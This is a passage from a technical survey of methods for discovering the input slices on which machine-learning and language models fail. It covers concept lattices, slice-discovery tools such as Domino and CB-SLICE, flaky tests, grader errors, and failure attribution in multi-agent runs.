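*On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* (Kwuida and Ignatov, 2021) defines the method in terms of formal concepts. A positive hypothesis is a non-empty set of properties that is closed within the positive examples and that no negative example has in full. A negative hypothesis has the same definition with the positive and negative examples swapped. The method classifies a new case as positive if it matches a positive hypothesis and no negative one, and leaves it undecided if it matches both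 kinds or neither.

The example has eight bank customers, four positive and four negative. Three of the positive customers and none of the negative ones have a high salary, so "high salary" is a positive hypothesis. "Secondary education" is a negative one. A new customer with both properties therefore stays unclassified.

With failures as the positive examples, a hypothesis would be a set of properties that some failures share and no passing input has. The running example has no such hypothesis and no exact implication that ends in FAIL. It has no hypothesis for passing either, because every combination of properties includes failures.

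More columns would produce hypotheses, but not necessarily useful ones. With enough tags, nearly every failing document would have a unique combination of properties, which would count as a hypothesis by itself. This already happens among the eight customers, where one positive hypothesis is the complete description of a single middle-aged woman. *A Meta-Learning Algorithm for Interrogative Agendas* (Acar, De Domenico and colleagues, 2023) describes many later classifiers that modify the JSM method. For a model with background errors, the modification would have to tolerate some exceptions, as association rules do.

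### How large a lattice becomes

A lattice is useful to a person only if it is small enough to read, and its size depends heavily on the table. Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, built three lattices to decide which attributes an image classifier should learn in its earlier and later layers:

| Dataset | Classes (rows) | Attributes (columns) | Cells with a cross | Concepts |
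|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 50 | 85 | 36.8% | 64,315 |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 700 | 2.6% | 1,593 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 700 | 2.3% | 915 |

The smallest table has by far the largest lattice, because more than a third of its cells contain a cross. Computing all 64,315 concepts took only 37 seconds, so the obstacle is reading them. Tables of evaluation results can be even denser. If each yes/no attribute has one column for "yes" and another for "no", as in DivExplorer, exactly half of the cells contain a cross.

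Lattices of a few hundred concepts are easier to inspect. *Quantifying the Conceptual Error in Dimensionality Reduction* (2021) starts from a table of 41 domestic animals and 55 uses for them, whose lattice has 292 concepts. Compressing the table reduces this to 148. In the paper's drawings, red marks the groups of animals that the compression got wrong, and most of these are near the top of the lattice. These are errors of data compression, not wrong predictions.

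The simplest way to shrink a lattice is to keep only concepts that match enough rows. Kashnitsky and Ignatov call the result an iceberg lattice. With a minimum of 100 documents, the running example would lose only the concept {L, T, S, P}.

### One wrong tag

Small errors in the data can also change which sets are closed. Suppose that one of the 40 documents with all four properties loses its P tag by mistake. One scan is now not tagged as a PDF, so {S} matches 260 documents but {S, P} matches only 259, and the lattice lists them separately. {L, S}, {T, S} and {L, T, S} split from their PDF versions in the same way. One wrong cell out of 4,000 raises the number of concepts from nine to 13, while the error rates hardly change.

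*Finding Robust Itemsets Under Subsampling* (2019) states the general rule that any set of properties becomes closed as soon as the table gains one row with exactly those properties. Setting a minimum size doesn't reliably remove the extra concepts this creates. In the table with the wrong tag, a minimum of 100 documents removes four small concepts but keeps both {S} and {S, P}.

Stability indices deal with this more directly. Kwuida and Ignatov describe one kind that measures how well a concept survives the deletion of rows. For a concept with extent X and intent P, it is:

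- stability = (number of subsets of X whose shared properties are exactly P) / 2^|X|

A concept's stability is the probability that it keeps its intent if each row has an even chance of being deleted. {S}, {L, S}, {T, S} and {L, T, S} exist as separate concepts only because of the mistagged document, so each has a stability of about 0.5. The nine original concepts have a stability close to 1, so a threshold of 0.9 would restore the original lattice. The threshold would not filter out repeated mistakes. If four documents with all four properties lost the same tag, the stability of the extra concepts would rise to about 0.94.

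Another index measures how robust a concept is to deleting columns, as the share of subsets of its intent that select the same rows as the full intent. It is less suited to finding causes of failure. In the original lattice, {L, T} is the stronger cause but scores only 0.25 because selecting its documents requires both properties, while {S, P} scores 0.5 because S alone selects the same documents.

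Calculating stability can take a lot of computation on large tables. *Finding Robust Itemsets Under Subsampling* reports that an exact robustness test for closed sets needs too much computation to be practical, and offers heuristics instead.

A looser remedy is to keep only one of any set of slices that overlap almost completely. *What makes my queries slow?* (2021), which looks for groups of slow database queries, measures overlap as the number of cases two groups share divided by the number in at least one of them. It keeps the best group, removes all others whose overlap with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the groups that remain. {S} and {S, P} have an overlap of 259/260, so any reasonable threshold would leave only one of them. The method also handles near-duplicates that exact closure keeps as separate concepts. For example, two of the Titanic groups that Zeev-Ben-Mordehai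 and colleagues found contain 42 and 43 men, and differ by a single passenger. A high threshold leaves near-duplicates in the list, while a low one can remove a slice that matters.

Patterns that allow exceptions from the start have a different drawback, which is that two different patterns can match exactly the same rows. *Enhancing Clustering* (2026) proves that this never happens with closed sets, and shows that the guarantee is lost once patterns may have exceptions. A further filter then has to remove the duplicates.

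## Obtaining properties for images, text and other raw inputs

An engineer who starts with a folder of images or a log of prompts has no table to mine, and no instrumentation to fill one in. The columns can come from several other sources, each with its own errors:

| Source | Possible column for the document model | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| existing metadata | file format | the database lacks the property that matters |
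| threshold on a measured quantity | more than 20 pages | the cut-off is in the wrong place |
| features read from a network | one of the numbers inside a vision model | the number has no name, or the network ignores the property |
| clusters described afterwards | "looks like an invoice" | the description fits only some members |
| tags or hypotheses from a language or vision-language model | "contains a table" | the tagger overlooks the property or sees it where it is absent |

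Once the columns exist, the mining methods described earlier apply unchanged.

### A cause without a column

Eyuboglu and colleagues list published cases in which the relevant property was missing from the data. For example, some melanoma detection models had learned to rely on the ink dermatologists use to mark suspicious spots, and did worse on melanomas without ink. Hospitals have little reason to record this ink in a database.

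In the running example, suppose that nobody records whether a document contains a table. The 1,000 test cases then form four groups:

| Recorded combination | Test cases | Failures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| L only | 240 | 48 | 20% |
| S only | 160 | 32 | 20% |
| L and S | 100 | 36 | 36% |

The strong cause {L, T}, with an error rate of 53.3%, now appears only as a weak effect of length, with a lift of 1.75 instead of 3.78. The smaller table also looks complete, because two independent causes that each made 20% of documents fail would together give 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, which is exactly the rate for long scans. An engineer would conclude that length does as much harm as scanning, and might collect more long documents for training, although length alone does no harm. No calculation on these four rows can reveal the mistake, so someone has to read the failing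 documents and notice the tables.

### Wrong values in a column

A column can also exist but contain errors. Their effect on {L, T} depends on which documents they concern:

| Error | Documents in {L, T} | Failures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 120 | 64 | 53.3% |
| tagger misses 30 tables at random | 90 | 48 | 53.3% |
| tagger misses 30 tables, all in failing documents | 90 | 34 | 37.8% |
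| tagger sees tables in 22 long documents without any, two of which fail | 142 | 66 | 46.5% |
| lower cut-off for "long" adds 60 documents with tables, six of which fail | 180 | 70 | 38.9% |

Random omissions of a tag reduce only the support. Omissions that coincide with failures are more harmful, and they are plausible when the tagger is a language model. A table with faint lines, for example, may cause errors in both the tagger and the model under test, so the tag is missing from the failing inputs it would help the engineer explain.

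### Clusters with a description

Many methods for images avoid choosing properties in advance. They convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar images get similar lists, and look for groups of errors among the embeddings. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, has three steps:

1. Compute the embeddings with a network such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions and can therefore place images and phrases in the same space.
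2. Fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups. Each group has its own typical embedding, correct label and predicted label. A weight γ determines how much the two labels count, so a higher γ favours groups with one kind of error, such as false alarms.
3. Describe each group with the phrase t that has the highest value of z(t) · (z(group) − z(class)). Here z(t) is the phrase's embedding, and the other two are averages over the group and over its most common class.

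Subtracting the class average keeps the method from describing every group of bird pictures as "bird".

The choice of network matters in the first step. For everyday photographs and portraits, the tested classifier's own internal values gave results almost 15 percentage points worse than CLIP's. The gap was much smaller when the classifier had learned to rely on a misleading cue. Eyuboglu and colleagues say this is probably because the internal values of such a classifier contain information about the cue.

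### Tests with planted slices

Before Domino, researchers mostly judged such methods by looking at a few of the groups they returned. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings in which they knew the right answer. They started from datasets with rich labels and planted one of three kinds of slice:

- **Rare.** They removed most examples of a subtype, so that it made up only 1% to 10% of its class.
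- **Correlation.** They selected examples so that the class went together with some other property, with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8.
- **Noisy labels.** They gave 1% to 30% of a subtype wrong labels.

As an example of a correlation slice, suppose the task is to recognise birds, and of 1,000 images, 500 show a bird and 500 show sky, with some showing both. The correlation between bird and sky is 0.6 if 400 images show both, 400 show neither, 100 show a bird without sky and 100 show sky without a bird. A model trained on these images can do fairly well by detecting sky, but it will then fail on the last two groups.

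Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a model on each dataset and kept the setting only if accuracy was at least ten points lower on the planted slice than elsewhere. A trained model may also have other weaknesses, and a method that finds one of them would get no credit. They therefore also simulated models whose errors outside the planted slice were random. These models are less realistic but have only one slice to find.

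The score is precision-at-10. Each method ranks the members of every slice it finds, and the score is the share of the top ten that belong to the planted slice, taken from the discovered slice where that share is highest. Domino, the best method of 2022, identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Its top-ranked description was the slice's exact name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of the image settings, depending on the kind of slice, and the name was among the top ten phrases in 49% to 57%.

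On correlation slices in everyday images, a trivial method that only sorts examples by their correct and predicted labels did better than Domino's mixture model. In the bird example, the missed birds are mostly those without sky and the false alarms are mostly images of sky, so this sorting already comes close to the planted slices. Correlation slices made up 520 of the 984 settings with everyday images.

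Precision-at-10 also ignores everything below the top ten, and it has no penalty for reporting extra slices that don't exist.

### From concepts to slices

Konforti and colleagues object that a description from an outside network such as CLIP may be unrelated to the cause of the failure. Their method, CB-SLICE, works on concept bottleneck models, which predict in two stages. The first stage estimates whether each concept on a list, such as "black bill" or "lake", is present. The second stage predicts the class from these estimates alone, so every error comes from a wrong estimate or from the way the second stage combines them.

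CB-SLICE needs such a model and a validation set in which each example is labelled with its correct class and a correct yes or no for every concept. It uses only the examples that the model got wrong and works in three steps.

**Selecting concepts.** For each error and each concept i, CB-SLICE sets the concept to "absent" and then to "present", and measures how far the predicted class probabilities move:

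- score(i) = (1 − cᵢ) × D(absent) + cᵢ × D(present)

Here cᵢ is the model's probability that the concept is present, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the original prediction, which is 0 if the prediction doesn't change. In the experiments, the second stage receives each concept as a yes or no, so setting a concept to its current value has no effect. The score is then the probability of the other value multiplied by the effect of switching to it. It is highest for influential concepts that the model predicts with low confidence, whether or not those predictions are correct. CB-SLICE averages the scores within each correct class and keeps the top ten concepts per class.

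A mixture model groups the errors into slices by the AI model's confidence in the selected concepts. It is also trained to find slices that predict both the true concepts and the AI model's estimates of them. Members of a slice should therefore share the same mistakes, for example medium-sized birds that the AI model took for small ones.

To describe a slice, CB-SLICE switches each concept again and measures how much the example's slice membership changes. The concepts with the largest average effect become the slice's keywords. CB-SLICE also ranks slices by how informative they are, using a score that favours slices whose members lie close together and receive the same wrong class, and penalises very small slices.

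The keywords can distinguish two kinds of defect. In one dataset, the task is to add two handwritten digits between 0 and 3. In one slice, the model misread the right-hand 3 as a 2, so the concept was wrong. In another slice, the model recognised both digits as 1 but still gave the wrong sum. The training data had 225 such pairs in red and only 25 in the usual grey, so the second stage had not learned that combination without the colour.

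Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with earlier methods on planted or well-known slices in four datasets. They used precision-at-10 and a measure of homogeneity. For homogeneity, they match each known slice to the discovered slice with the best top ten, then calculate what share of that whole discovered slice belongs to the known one. If nine of the top ten match but only 38 of all 50 members do, precision-at-10 is 0.9 and homogeneity is 0.76. With both stages trained together, the averages over five runs were:

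| Dataset (precision-at-10 / homogeneity) | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: birds on the wrong background | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| CelebA: blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift: cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| digit sums: rare pairs | 0.41 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

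HiBug2 is the closest of these to rule mining. It lists all combinations of up to three concepts and keeps those with below-average accuracy.

The comparison favours CB-SLICE in two ways. First, CB-SLICE analyses only errors, which Konforti and colleagues suggest is why it does well. The accuracy figures for Waterbirds imply about 95 errors, of which 30 are landbirds on water and 16 are waterbirds on land. A single slice containing all the errors would have a homogeneity of 0.24, the same as Domino's, whereas a single slice containing all 3,696 images would have 0.03. Second, CB-SLICE returned more slices, for example ten on Waterbirds against Domino's four, and smaller slices tend to be more homogeneous. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge this but consider small, uniform slices more useful for repair.

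Scores from different papers are hard to compare for similar reasons. *GH-ESD* lists a precision-at-10 of 1.0 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 to 0.72. One likely reason is that they rebuilt the validation set so that birds on the wrong background were as rare as in training, about 5% of images, whereas the official set has equal shares of both backgrounds.

CB-SLICE's main limitation is that it can't analyse an ordinary network. An engineer who has one must train a bottleneck model as a substitute, which may fail more often. On outdoor cats, the ordinary network in the experiments was right 68% of the time and the bottleneck model only 38%. The concept list must also include the cause of the failure. Without "contains a table", CB-SLICE would have the same blind spot as the reduced table above.

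### Failures that depend on relations

Tags describe one thing at a time, and *GH-ESD* argues that some failures don't break down into independent tags. An object detector may mistake a dumpster for a truck because they look alike, or miss a bicycle partly hidden behind a person. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't record which object is in front of the other.

The GH-ESD method therefore starts from whole sentences. A language model suggests likely difficulties from a description of the task, and further suggestions come from captions of regions in the actual images. For each sentence and each object, a vision-language model then answers whether the sentence applies. Instead of a plain yes or no, GH-ESD uses the model's internal scores for the two answers, which it converts into a number between 0 and 1:

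- match = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

GH-ESD then considers only objects whose match with the sentence exceeds a threshold (0.5 by default), and keeps the sentence if errors on these objects become more frequent as the match gets stronger.

To test GH-ESD, its developers at Apple collected errors that four object detectors and a segmentation model made on about 12,000 images. Three researchers defined 42 kinds of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning errors to them. For object detection, GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2. GH-ESD returned 102 slices, of which 74% matched a known kind of failure in meaning, and covered 90% of the known kinds. HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% matched, and covered 71%.

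These figures probably overstate the advantage of sentences, because the experts wrote the known failures as sentences too, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that helped to write GH-ESD's hypotheses, judged whether the meanings matched. The objection also concerns the choice of tags more than the use of a table. "A person partly hides the bicycle" can be a yes/no column, and a rule miner could combine it with "at night". The difficulty is thinking of the column. The task description helped more with this than the images did, since hypotheses from the description alone reached 0.62 and those from the images alone reached 0.21.

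### Can automatic methods recover known slices?

Text often comes with labels that allow a direct check. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why teaching people a language model's weaknesses had not helped them answer questions more accurately with the model in an earlier study. They considered three explanations: the failures might form no groups, automatic methods might describe the groups badly, or the earlier study might have measured the wrong thing.

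For the first, they sorted a model's answers by existing labels: the subject of exam questions in the benchmark MMLU, and the school standard tested by each of 4,900 mathematics problems from MathCAMPS. They looked for groups with an error rate of at least one third. On MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2%. In health subjects from MMLU, GPT-3.5-turbo had two, which contained 36.7% of its errors. Failure groups therefore existed, but in mathematics from MMLU every subject reached the one-third threshold, so the groups only showed that the model was poor at mathematics in general.

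Stringham and colleagues then gave four automatic methods the answers without the labels. Another language model rated how well the best description matched each known group, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The table summarises seven combinations of model and dataset, or six for the last method:

| Method | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| show a language model all the failures and ask what they share | 3.6 | 2.9–4.5 |
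| ask it how the failures differ from the passes | 3.0 | 2.4–3.4 |
| cluster embeddings, describe each cluster and refine with counterexamples | 2.9 | 2.4–3.1 |
| link overlapping clusters into a graph and describe the parts with most errors | 3.2 | 1.7–4.5 |

A description rated 4 was usually detailed enough to teach, while one rated 3 often left out something important. No method reliably reached 4. The simplest method did best on average although it was given no passing answers, but the rating may overstate its quality because only the best match for each known group counts. A method is not penalised for also listing common topics on which the model does no worse than usual.

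For the third explanation, 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, saw 20 exam questions and said whether they would use the model for each one. They then learned the earlier study's descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0009).

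The results varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Where it fell, participants seem to have applied a description to questions that it didn't fit. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the taught weaknesses, so part of the gain may reflect a general change in trust. There was no control group that judged the questions twice without teaching. The study supports teaching people about slices if they can tell which inputs belong to them.

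### Categories of error instead of input

Some recent systems have language models describe what went wrong in an answer. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, an analyst model receives a wrong answer along with the question, any reference answer and, if available, correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution requires, identifies the first major mistake and gives it a short label. A language model then merges the labels into categories. This produced 17 categories from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The most common were leaving out a required element (15.6%) and misunderstanding the task (11.5%).

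Because these categories describe answers, they apply only after a failure, whereas a mined rule such as {L, T} → FAIL lets an engineer recognise a risky document before the model answers. The system also never examines passing answers, so the categories have no error rates. An engineer could combine the two approaches by replacing FAIL with a category. In the document example, this might show that long documents with tables mostly lead to numbers from the wrong row, while scans lead to misread words. That would help separate two causes that a single FAIL column mixes together. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* makes a simple comparison of this kind on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where factual errors were more common in health questions than in history questions.

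*ProbeLLM* describes a system that also writes new test questions, so it can find weaknesses that the original data don't cover. It arranges the questions in a tree and repeatedly chooses one from which to generate another. The choice follows a formula from game-playing programs:

- priority = failures/visits + β × √(log(parent's visits)/visits)

The first term favours questions whose variants often made the model fail, and the second favours those with few variants so far. Some new questions move to a different topic, while others change only details. The system uses questions with checkable answers and can search the web or run code to verify them. The clustering described earlier then uses both the question and the mistake.

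In the document example, such a search could discover the effect of tables without a T column, because it finds failures first and describes them afterwards. But it generates questions that the model is likely to get wrong, so GPT-4o-mini's 65% failure rate on the questions generated from MMLU is not its failure rate on ordinary questions. To get an error rate for a newly discovered property, an engineer has to mark which inputs in an ordinary sample have it, then count the passes as well as the failures among them.

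## Failures that vary between runs and verdicts that are wrong

Failure rules depend on the verdict column, which the earlier sections took as given. In practice, a test case can contain a cause of failure and still pass, its verdict can change from one run to the next, and the recorded verdict can be wrong. All three happen in ordinary software as well as in AI models:

| Problem | In a program | In the document model | Can reruns reveal it? |
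|---|---|---|---|
| cause present, test passes | a run executes the faulty line but prints the right result | the model answers correctly on a long document with a table | only if the outcome varies |
| verdict changes between runs | a test needs a web service that is sometimes down | the model gives a different answer the second time | usually |
| verdict is wrong | the test expects the wrong value | the grader rejects a correct answer | not if the reference answer is wrong |

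### Tests that pass by luck

Software engineers call it "coincidental correctness" when a test executes a fault but still passes. Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, give the example of a function that should return the middle of three numbers. One line stores y as the result where it should store x. For the inputs 3, 3 and 5, both x and y are 3, so the test executes the faulty line and passes. One of the example's six tests fails. The coincidental pass lowers the faulty line's Tarantula score from 1 to 0.83 and its lift from 5 to 3.

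A fault can also make a value inside the program wrong without affecting the output. For instance, if a later line uses only the value's remainder after division by 3, a 4 that should have been a 1 has no effect on the result.

To measure how common this is, Abou Assi and colleagues added two checks to the code for each of 395 real bugs in the Defects4J benchmark. One check recorded whether a test reached the defect, and the other whether the defect also made the program's internal state wrong. For every failing test, 60.5 passing tests reached the defect, and in 38.1 of them it also made the internal state wrong. Across the benchmark, the rule "executes the defect" → FAIL would therefore have a confidence of at most 1/61.5, or 1.6%, compared with 53.3% for {L, T} → FAIL in the document model.

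Such a rule can still have a high lift because failures are rare in software. *FDG* (An and Yoo, 2021) lists five Defects4J projects with about 1,500 to 5,000 tests each, of which two to four fail on average for a given bug. With an overall failure rate of about 0.1%, even a rule with a confidence of 1.6% has a lift of more than ten.

In *Detection of Coincidentally Correct Test Cases through Random Forests*, Dass, Xue and Siami Namin (2020) try to detect lucky passes automatically, and then either change their verdicts to FAIL or leave them out. For a model, this would be circular. If an engineer changed the verdicts of the 56 long documents with tables that pass, the error rate of {L, T} would rise to 100% only because the engineer already believed that this combination causes failures. A programmer can check whether a variable has the right value at a given line, but nobody can say what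 the model's internal values should have been. The 56 passes are also useful evidence, because they show that a table in a long document makes failure more likely but not certain.

### Tests whose verdict changes

A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same version of a program. Gruber and Fraser (2023), in *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, ran test suites 800 times each and found 5,741 flaky tests in 476 Python projects. Most of these depended on the order in which the tests ran. Among the others, the most common causes were network connections and random numbers.

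Even slight flakiness can greatly reduce the accuracy with which a tool selects relevant statements. *FlakiMe* (2019) describes an experiment with ARJA, a program repair tool that ignores statements with an Ochiai score below 0.1. When every test had a 1% chance of failing at random, both precision (the share of selected statements that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant statements that ARJA selected) fell by more than 90%.

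This happens because random failures quickly outnumber real ones. Suppose that two of 2,700 tests fail because of a fault, and that 20 passing tests also execute the faulty line. The line's Ochiai score is 2/√(2 × 22) = 0.30. If 27 unrelated tests then fail at random, the score falls to 2/√(29 × 22) = 0.08, and ARJA ignores the line.

A ranked list is affected less than a fixed threshold, because a higher total number of failures lowers every line's Ochiai score by the same factor, which doesn't change their order. Gruber and Fraser summarise two studies that are consistent with this. In one, localisation became worse for 90 of 387 bugs and better for none. In the other, most of the 28 bugs stayed within 25% of their original rank.

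Reruns can improve the ranking, depending on how an engineer combines them. Gruber and Fraser found that 80.3% of flaky tests executed different lines in different runs, compared with 11.9% of stable tests. A line that runs only when the test fails, or only when it passes, is a consequence of the random event and can't be its source. Their method therefore counts a line as executed by a flaky test only if every run of the test executed it, and as executed by a stable test if at least one run did. It then compares flaky tests with stable ones, whereas ordinary localisation compares failing tests with passing ones.

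On 81 flaky tests, this reduced the share of code a programmer would have to read by 18.7% on average, compared with using a single run. A simpler approach, which counted a line as executed if any run had executed it, did worse than using a single run.

### Tests with the wrong expected result

Wrong verdicts are a particular risk when a tool writes the tests. An and Yoo describe a generator that records a program's current behaviour and treats it as correct. Given a faulty maths library, it produced a test that passes only if the library returns −1653 as the larger of 0 and −1653. A person therefore has to judge whether each generated test describes the right behaviour.

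An and Yoo simulated this work for 349 bugs. They started with the tests already known to fail and added ten generated tests one at a time. When every judgement was correct, the added tests raised the number of bugs with the faulty method in the top ten from 68 to about 148. They then reversed between 10% and 90% of the judgements at random. The results worsened gradually, and adding tests still helped when 30% of the judgements were wrong. One reason is that correct judgements on later tests can make up for earlier mistakes.

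Some wrong verdicts can be found automatically. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (2025) describes a method that compares the verdicts in a test suite with those of a trained predictor. It identified wrong verdicts with more than 67% accuracy for most of the programs in the experiment. But the predictor learns from only 21 tests, so a few wrong verdicts among them can make it too unreliable to find the others.

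### Why AI evaluations have the same problems

A language model's answers vary between runs because the software usually picks each word or word fragment at random, according to probabilities the model calculates. Always picking the most probable one removes most of the variation, but not all. A server processes many requests together, and the number of requests in the group can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which affects rounding. If two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is picked and all the text after it.

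The more steps an agent takes, the more opportunities its runs have to differ. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* describes a team of AI agents that failed to find the volume of a fish bag in a university paper. In four more attempts at the same task, the team succeeded twice. Such results are normal for a language model, but an engineer would consider a software test that produced them defective.

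Reference answers are less certain when they depend on human judgement. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked experts to mark the step at which each failed agent run could no longer succeed. The experts' independent answers had an agreement score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Chen and colleagues also examined Who&When, an older benchmark of 184 failed runs, and found that the logs of at least 21% of the runs contained too little information to identify the responsible step reliably.

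Free-text answers often need an automatic grader, which may itself be a language model. How reliable it is depends on the task. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the logs of the 184 failed runs, and it named the responsible step in only 16.3% of them. Deciding whether a final answer matches a reference is usually much easier, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary grading. An engineer should therefore measure a grader's accuracy on the task it will be used for.

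### How wrong verdicts weaken a rule

Suppose that a grader records a share a of the passes as failures and a share b of the failures as passes. If these shares are the same everywhere, a slice with a true error rate e has the following recorded rate:

- recorded rate = (1 − b) × e + a × (1 − e) = a + (1 − a − b) × e

The term a is the same for every slice, so it cancels when one error rate is subtracted from another. The difference between any two error rates is therefore multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a and b both at 10%, the gap between {L, T} and the whole dataset falls from 39.2 to 31.4 percentage points.

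The two kinds of mistake affect lift differently:

| Grader | Recorded rate for {L, T} | Recorded rate overall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes no mistakes | 53.3% | 14.1% | 3.78 |
| misses 10% of failures | 48.0% | 12.7% | 3.78 |
| rejects 10% of correct answers | 58.0% | 22.7% | 2.56 |
| does both | 52.7% | 21.3% | 2.47 |

Missed failures lower both rates in the same proportion, so they reduce the support but leave the lift unchanged. Correct answers recorded as failures do more harm because passes far outnumber failures. In the last row, about 86 of the 213 recorded failures are correct answers.

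As long as a + b is below 1, the slices keep their order, but weaker causes may fall below a fixed threshold. The lift of S, for example, drops from 1.85 to 1.45. An engineer can estimate a and b by grading a random sample by hand, then recover the true rate:

- true rate = (recorded rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

### Errors concentrated in one slice

The formula no longer works if the grader makes more mistakes on some inputs than on others. Suppose 100 of the 400 documents with none of the three properties come with a question about a date. The model gets five of these questions wrong. The grader also rejects 50 of the 95 correct answers, because the model writes "3 May 2024" where the reference answer has "2024-05-03".

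| Slice | Real failures | Recorded failures | Recorded rate | Recorded lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| date questions (100) | 5 | 55 | 55.0% | 2.88 |
| {L, T} (120) | 64 | 64 | 53.3% | 2.79 |
| all (1,000) | 141 | 191 | 19.1% | 1 |

The date questions now rank above the strongest real cause, although the model does unusually well on them. The grader is right in 95% of all cases, which is higher than the 90% in the earlier example, where the order of the slices stayed correct. The grader's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the slices are real.

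Concentrated errors can also hide a cause. If the grader misreads poor scans in the same way as the model, it will accept some of the model's wrong answers. If it missed half of the failures on scans and none elsewhere, the lift of S would fall from 1.85 to 1.22.

*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar concentration of mistakes when language models had to identify the agent responsible for a failure. The mistakes often involved the same few agents, such as one that checks results and one that browses the web. These agents often work late in a task, when earlier errors first become visible, so a model can mistake the agent where an error appears for the one that caused it.

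An engineer should therefore check a sample of a slice's verdicts by hand, including some passes, before trying to repair the slice. In the example, 50 of the 55 recorded failures on date questions are actually correct answers.

### What repeated runs can fix

Repeated runs reduce only some of the uncertainty in a slice's error rate. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model fails on document i in any one run. The variance of a single verdict has two parts:

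- variation between inputs = the variance of pᵢ across the documents
- variation within inputs = the average of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

If an engineer draws n documents at random and runs each one k times independently, the variance of the measured error rate is:

- (between + within/k) / n

More runs reduce only the second part, whereas more documents reduce both. The 120 documents in {L, T} could have an error rate of 53.3% for very different reasons:

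| Behaviour of the documents | Standard error, one run each | Standard error, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 64 always fail and 56 never do | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| half fail 90.0% of the time, half 16.7% | 4.6 points | 3.5 points |
| every document fails 53.3% of the time | 4.6 points | 1.4 points |

Running each document once can't distinguish these cases. In the middle one, running all 120 documents a second time reduces the standard error to 4.0 points, but running 120 new documents once each reduces it to 3.2. If new documents cost the same as repeats, they are at least as good for estimating a slice's error rate. Repeats are more useful for finding the documents that fail every time, which are the easiest to investigate.

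The engineer also has to decide how to record ten verdicts in one cell. Recording FAIL if any run failed is a poor choice. A document with a 5% failure rate has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. If every document in the running example fails at the rate of its exact combination, the overall error rate would rise to about 58% and the lift of {L, T} would fall from 3.78 to 1.72. Recording the share of runs that failed leaves the expected rates unchanged, and the follow-up to DivExplorer accepts such numbers as outcomes.

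Rerunning a question doesn't correct a wrong reference answer. If the model always writes the date in the same format and the grader always rejects that format, the question fails on every run and looks like a reproducible failure.

Similarly, using several graders can cancel out their individual mistakes but not the ones they share. Xia and colleagues trained a judge on the comments of several evaluators, all of which used the same language model with different instructions. On the shorter runs in Who&When, using three evaluators instead of one raised the share of correctly identified agents from 35.7% to 69.1%. Using five or seven brought no consistent improvement.

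### Rerunning a failed task to find the responsible action

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* uses the variation between runs to find out what went wrong in one of them. Its method, FAMAS, treats each run of a task as a test case and each action as a property:

1. Run the failed task another 20 times.
2. Have a language model convert each log into a list of entries, each with an agent, its action and the resulting state, and group entries that mean the same.
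3. Record which runs contain each entry and whether each run succeeded.
4. Score every entry from the original failed run and report the one with the highest score.

The score starts from a formula called Kulczynski2. If f of the F failed runs and p of the successful runs contain an action, the formula is:

- Kulczynski2 = ½ × (f/F + f/(f + p))

This is the average of the action's confidence and the share of failures it covers, which Ochiai also combines. FAMAS gives less weight to runs that contain an action many times, then multiplies the score by three factors. Two of them measure how typical the action is of its agent, and each can at most double the score. The third has a much larger effect and depends on how often the action occurs in the original failed run. With the default settings, it is 1 for an action that occurs once and 7.6 for one that occurs twice. This suits agents that keep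 repeating a mistake, as in the fish-bag task, where the agents made a badly worded web search at step 3 and another at step 21.

FAMAS found the responsible action in 54 of the 184 failed runs in Who&When, or 29.35%, and the responsible agent in 106, or 57.61%. The results for actions differ greatly between short and long logs:

| Method | Short logs (126 runs) | Long logs (58 runs) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
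| random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% | 14.4% |
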